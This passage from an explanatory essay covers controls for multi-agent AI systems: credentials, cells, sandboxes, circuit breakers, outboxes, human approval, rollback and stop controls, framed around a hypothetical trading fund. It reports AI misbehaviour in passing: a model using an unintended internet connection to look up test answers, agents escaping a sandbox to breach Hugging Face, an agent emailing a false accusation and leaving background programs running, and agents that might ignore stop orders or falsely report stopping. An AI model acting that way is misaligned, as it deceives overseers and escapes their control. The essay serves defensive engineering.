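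These amounts are exposure, meaning the value of the orders, and the loss is often much smaller. If the company buys $250,000 worth of shares by mistake and sells them for 2% less, it loses $5,000 plus fees. Knight Capital lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. But if the agents order non-refundable goods that nobody needs, the company could lose nearly everything it spent. If they sell shares the company doesn't own, a rising price could make the loss larger than the original orders. Some damage has no order value, such as the false accusation that the agent Ash emailed to its contacts.

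### Narrow, short-lived credentials

A credential is a password, key or digital token that proves a program's right to do something. The order agent's token could allow it to buy shares in one account but not to withdraw money or raise its own limits, and the token could expire after five minutes. If the agent then accidentally wrote the token into a shared file, someone who found it the next day couldn't use it.

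Narrow credentials limit the kinds of action an agent can take, but not how much damage the allowed actions can do. Using valid tokens, the 20 agents could still place $60 million of orders in five minutes.

Agents have often had much broader access than this. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a default in which an agent can call any of its tools at any time, even when an attacker may be controlling it. Relying on the model to use that access carefully is risky. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 500 attacks each in two kinds of agent. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that choose each step as they go, and 79.05% against agents that write a plan first.

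Permission checks outside the model do much better. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that refuses any action the agent isn't specifically authorized to take. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in agents' tasks, it reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 45.63% to 5.09%, and on GPT-5.4 from 33.23% to zero. Agents sometimes lost permissions they needed, and in tests without attacks, the share of tasks they completed fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on model and benchmark.

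These results are poor evidence about ordinary mistakes. Attackers usually try to make an agent do something outside its task, which a permission check can recognise. An agent that misreads a price still acts within its task, so the same check would let most of the invented fund's mistakes through.

Agents can also get around limits on their permissions by delegating. An agent without permission to pay a supplier may ask one that has it, and the second agent may assume that someone has approved the request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that each agent pass on only the permissions a job needs, and that software check them again when an agent acts. In the paper's example, a manager mistakenly authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only when negotiations began, days earlier, so it closes a deal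 for more than $10,000.

### Separate accounts and cells

Cloud operators often divide a service into cells, which are complete copies with their own accounts and databases. Each cell serves some of the customers, so a failure in one affects only those customers.

The company could divide its 20 agents into four cells of five. If a corrupted price file reaches one cell, only five agents act on it. A limit of $62,500 per cell keeps the total exposure at $250,000, and the company no longer needs a common balance that every agent has to update. But a busy cell can't borrow an idle cell's allowance.

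Cells don't limit the damage when something they all share fails. If all four call the same model, an unannounced update to it changes all 20 agents, just as CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed millions of computers that had separate owners. The company can move its cells to a new model version one at a time, as in a canary release, but it can't stagger a change that the provider makes without telling it. The cells also share the program that assigns their work and the service that issues their credentials, and if either fails, every cell could stop.

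A sandbox isolates a single program by restricting the files, network connections and system commands it can use. It blocks only the routes that its builders thought to close. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 used an unintended internet connection to look up answers during a test.

Isolation can also interfere with useful work, because many tasks involve moving information between tools. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) compares two approaches. IsolateGPT, an isolation system, reduced task success by up to 34% and wrongly flagged up to 20% of legitimate work in tasks with several tools. SEAgent, a set of access rules enforced outside the model, completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The researchers built SEAgent themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing, but the results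 suggest that how much a boundary interferes with useful work depends heavily on its design.

### Circuit breakers and false trips

In ordinary software, a circuit breaker counts recent failed calls to another program. When the count passes a limit, the breaker "opens" and rejects further calls, which gives the failing program time to recover. After a pause, the breaker lets a few test calls through and returns to normal if they succeed.

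A breaker in an agent network needs to count something other than failed calls. One that counts error codes and late replies wouldn't have opened when the fund's data agent reported $5.00, because the message arrived on time and in the right format. The fund could instead count how often the agent's prices disagree with those from a second source.

Suppose the breaker compares 20 prices a minute, and 5% normally disagree for harmless reasons, such as slight timing differences. A fault then raises that share to 30%. The table assumes that disagreements occur independently and that the breaker runs around the clock.

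| Breaker opens when | False trips | Chance of catching the fault in any one minute | Average time to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more prices disagree | About 4 a day | 76% | 1.3 minutes |
| 8 or more prices disagree | 1 or 2 a year | 23% | 4.4 minutes |

Staff would soon ignore or disable a breaker that trips four times a day. The stricter rule avoids that problem but reacts slowly. Even a breaker that always caught a fault within a minute could let through $12 million of orders at the rate in the earlier example. The spending limit therefore has to restrict orders until the breaker opens.

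The effects of a false trip can also spread. If the risk agent's breaker opens and the order agent waits for its approval, all trading stops. In the flash crash, many firms' automatic pauses removed buyers that the market needed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests graded responses, in which software slows the agents before pausing them. This makes a false trip less disruptive, though the slowed agents can still do some harm.

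### Holding back an action until it is safe to release

In staging, an agent prepares an action without carrying it out. Software writes file changes to a temporary copy and holds emails and payments in a queue called an outbox. Once the software has checked the whole task, it either discards the changes or commits them, which makes them permanent and releases the outbox.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The agent can get a refund for the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't unsend the email. The Atomix system therefore makes the bookings immediately but holds the email until everything else has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

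The researchers tested each method on 500 emails that should not have been sent, for example because a step had failed or a check had rejected the task.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Cancelling or refunding earlier steps afterwards | 400 |
| Returning to a saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Holding each email until the task is complete | 0 |
| Holding emails, but with email mislabelled as an action that needs no holding | 300 |

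In a matching test, all the methods delivered the 500 legitimate emails, so holding the wrong emails didn't block legitimate ones. The last row shows how much the results depend on a person labelling each tool correctly. Atomix also can't help with actions that bypass it, and if a task has two irreversible actions, one may succeed before the other fails.

Staging also doesn't show whether an action is correct. If the fund had staged its purchase, the order would have waited in the outbox with the same wrong price. The delay would have helped only if another check during that time had revealed that 200,000 shares cost $10 million.

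In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) present a system that adds checks on how an agent arrived at an action. In one test, an agent runs a cleanup command in a folder it is allowed to use. A sandbox permits this, but Cordon detects that the command would delete many files and blocks the deletion before it takes effect. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in the main test, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five only afterwards.

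This test is less severe than it sounds, because the researchers built the workflows from five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address and compared Cordon with their own versions of existing defences. A new kind of mistake might match none of the rules. On two standard benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% either way on the other), so the checks don't seem to block much ordinary work.

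### Human approval and its limits

When a staged action is irreversible or unusually large, a person can decide whether to release it. The approval has to apply to the exact action the software carries out. Otherwise, a manager could approve the fund's $1 million purchase and the order agent could still spend $10 million. Setting a maximum price in the approval would prevent that.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests such a rule for computer commands. A policy gate examines each proposed command and issues a single-use approval valid only for that exact command. This design reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. At that rate, a task that needs ten legitimate actions has a 69% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, if refusals are independent. Jing's benchmark may contain more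 borderline cases than ordinary work does, but a company would still need someone to deal with the refusals.

Other systems help the agent continue after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) describes one that lets a blocked task resume once it meets the missing condition, such as approval from another party. The researchers observed no successful attacks on it in 20 kinds of long office task.

Approval also takes time. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, approving every risky workflow raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. A person would usually need far longer than those six extra seconds to understand a purchase before approving it.

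A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each order can handle 120 an hour, which is enough for the 80 an hour that the 20 trading agents normally place. During the 90-second fault, the agents produce 9,000 orders, which would take the same reviewer 75 hours to check. This backlog is harmless if unapproved orders stay in the outbox. If the software releases them automatically after a delay, orders produced by the fault can go out without review.

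On quiet days, if one order in 1,000 is bad, the reviewer sees a bad one about every 12 hours and spends the rest of the time approving good ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that people who repeatedly approve requests start to do so by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills to judge them. It recommends capping each reviewer's workload and slowing the agents down when requests exceed the cap. Companies can also slip known errors into the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch.

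The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. The company could release $2,000 orders automatically within the shared limit and send only larger or irreversible ones to a reviewer. Small mistakes would then get through, but the reviewer would have time to examine the larger orders.

### Undoing actions and repeating them safely

A rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state. It works well for files and databases that the company controls, if the saved copy includes everything the agent changed. Chen and colleagues compared Cordon with Git, the version-control tool. After Git's ordinary restore command, a median of 73 differences remained, and the agent couldn't resume its work in any of 15 trials. With an extra cleaning step, the agent could resume in 12 of the 15 trials. With Cordon, it resumed in all 15, and the rollback took about four thousandths of a second.

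A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund or the sale of shares bought by mistake. It rarely restores the original position completely. The fund could sell its 200,000 shares, but it would pay fees, and the sale might push the price down. It would still have to correct the wrong purchase price in its records.

Repairs can also create new errors. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent retries and charges the customer twice. The researchers tested two small Llama models on 12 workflows, with and without this kind of fault. Without it, the agents completed 83.54% of their runs. When the researchers added the fault to the runs that had succeeded, the agents recovered correctly in only 46.72%. Simply retrying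 duplicated an action in 53.33% of trials. Commercial models showed the same gap between ordinary success and recovery.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a code that identifies the request. If the server receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of making a second payment. In the three workflows whose servers supported these keys, every recovery succeeded without a duplicate. In five others, the server had no way to recognise a repeated request, and every retry created a duplicate. A company can't fix this by choosing a better model, because the key works only if the service receiving the request supports it.

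If the service doesn't, the agent can check whether the payment went through before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this reduced duplicate invoices and messages. But the original payment may not appear immediately, so an agent that checks too soon could still pay twice.

Repeating only the interrupted part of a task can also save work. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) found that when a tool failed late in a task, this kind of rollback used about 20% less energy per completed goal than restarting the whole task. The rollback restored both the conversation and the tools. Restoring only the conversation would leave the agent unaware of actions that had already taken effect.

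### A stop control outside the agents

A stop control has to work even when the agents don't cooperate or can't respond, so it is safest to build it into the systems they depend on. If agents trade for a company, for example, its broker can reject their credentials and cancel their pending orders. If the control is only a message telling the agents to stop, a faulty agent may ignore it or report that it has stopped when it hasn't.

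Shutting down agents has to include stopping everything they started. An agent named Ash used background programs to keep a file up to date, and they kept running after it had moved on to other work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that stopping an agent should also stop any agents it created. In case this fails, each agent should have a time limit, and the company should cap how many can run at once.

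Stopping everything immediately may leave work half done. If an agent has taken money from one account but hasn't yet paid it into another, someone needs to know which steps it completed before repairs can begin, so a stop control is much more useful with a complete record of actions. A stop control also can't recall anything that has already left the system, so a person who reacts within 90 seconds is still too late to stop the $18 million of orders.

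### Whether ordinary engineering is enough

Engineers disagree about whether AI agents need new kinds of protection, but there is a strong case for relying on established practice. Limits, cells, outboxes and idempotency keys existed before language models, and Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that Atomix combines older methods. In one of their tests, where 30% of tool calls failed, Atomix completed 57% of tasks correctly, compared with 53% for simply returning to a saved state and retrying. Chance could easily explain that difference.

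The argument against these methods is that they assume software behaves in a limited number of ways and fails recognisably. Agents can find routes nobody planned for, produce incorrect output that looks valid, and act faster than reviewers can follow.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, warns that agents meant to repair a system can make its failures worse. He is responding to Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea that AI agents should deal with most computer outages and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein accepts that agents will often succeed. But he argues that a control system has to be complex to handle many different problems, and that this complexity makes its behaviour hard to predict when something unfamiliar happens. He expects a serious incident in which agents try several repairs,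 each makes things worse, and people join only afterwards. Those people would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

This is a prediction, and Hochstein doesn't cite a case in which it has happened. But similar failures have happened without AI agents. Knight's engineers increased its losses by removing working code, and Amazon's automatic health checks removed healthy capacity during its outage. Agents may add to the danger because they can try many more kinds of repair than a fixed program.

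A rule enforced by software outside the agents could limit the damage from failed repairs. For example, after two failed repairs or ten minutes, the software could remove the agents' permission to make changes and call a person. Tane's plan lets the agent decide when it needs help, but an agent that has misunderstood the problem may not realise that it does. The rule would sometimes interrupt a repair that was about to work, but that seems acceptable in systems where a bad repair could cause a long outage.

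Established practice works best on irreversible actions. Holding 500 wrong emails kept all of them from going out, regardless of why the agents tried to send them. Agents' ability to find new routes matters less if every route passes through the same checkpoint. The broker can reject an order above the limit however the trading agents decide to buy shares. But this protection fails if agents can bypass the checkpoint. TechTarget reports that the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face first escaped their sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

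Shared dependencies are harder to handle. Cells should share as little as possible, but a company that rents its model can't give each cell an independent copy. Using different providers reduces the problem, though the company then has to test every model. A shared spending limit caps the cost when cells fail together, but it doesn't prevent the failure.

The sceptics are also right that circuit breakers and approvals have limits. When wrong outputs look normal, a breaker needs a new measure of failure, and that measure will sometimes be wrong too. Adding reviewers won't let approvals keep up with agents that produce thousands of requests a minute. The best answer to both problems is to rely less on recognising bad actions and more on limiting how much damage any action can do. The tools for this exist in older engineering, but companies have to apply them to groups of agents instead of one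 agent at a time.

### What one organisation can impose alone

A limit works only where somebody has the authority to enforce it. The Gradient Institute's report *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three tiers of governance. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, for example in an online marketplace. In an open environment, agents deal with unknown agents and no authority governs them all.

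The table applies the tiers to the boundaries in this section.

| Boundary | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The organisation sets them for every agent | Each organisation sets its own, and a shared identity system lets others verify them | It can restrict only its own agents |
| Spending and rate limits | It can set one limit for all agents | Members can agree on quotas for everyone | It can limit its own dealings with unknown agents |
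| Circuit breakers | It can pause the whole network | The marketplace can pause all members' agents | It can pause only its own agents |
| Undoing an action | It can restore its own systems | Members need cancellation periods and a way to settle disputes | It depends on the other party or the courts |
| Stop control | It can stop every agent | It can stop its own agents, and the marketplace can suspend others | It can stop only its own agents |

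A company can easily place itself in the wrong tier. If it builds a customer service agent to talk with people and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the company no longer controls every agent in the conversation. Even a company that controls all its agents usually depends on an outside provider for the model. If the provider updates the model without telling the company, the company can still restrict what its agents do, but it needs a contract with the provider to get advance notice.

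Irreversible actions are much harder to deal with once they involve another organisation. If a purchasing agent orders servers by mistake, its owner can cancel the order in its own records, but the supplier may already have shipped them or hired a subcontractor. The report recommends a waiting period before such deals become final. A company can delay its own orders, but it needs an agreement that lets it cancel after the supplier has accepted.

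Company-wide limits have the same problem as limits on individual agents. Suppose ten companies trade in the same marketplace, each with 20 agents on the same model and a shared limit of $250,000. Each company has capped its own exposure, but one unannounced update to the model could still produce $2.5 million of faulty orders in the same hour. No single company can limit that total, because it can't see or stop the others' agents. The marketplace could set a limit if its members agreed, but nobody could do so in an open environment.
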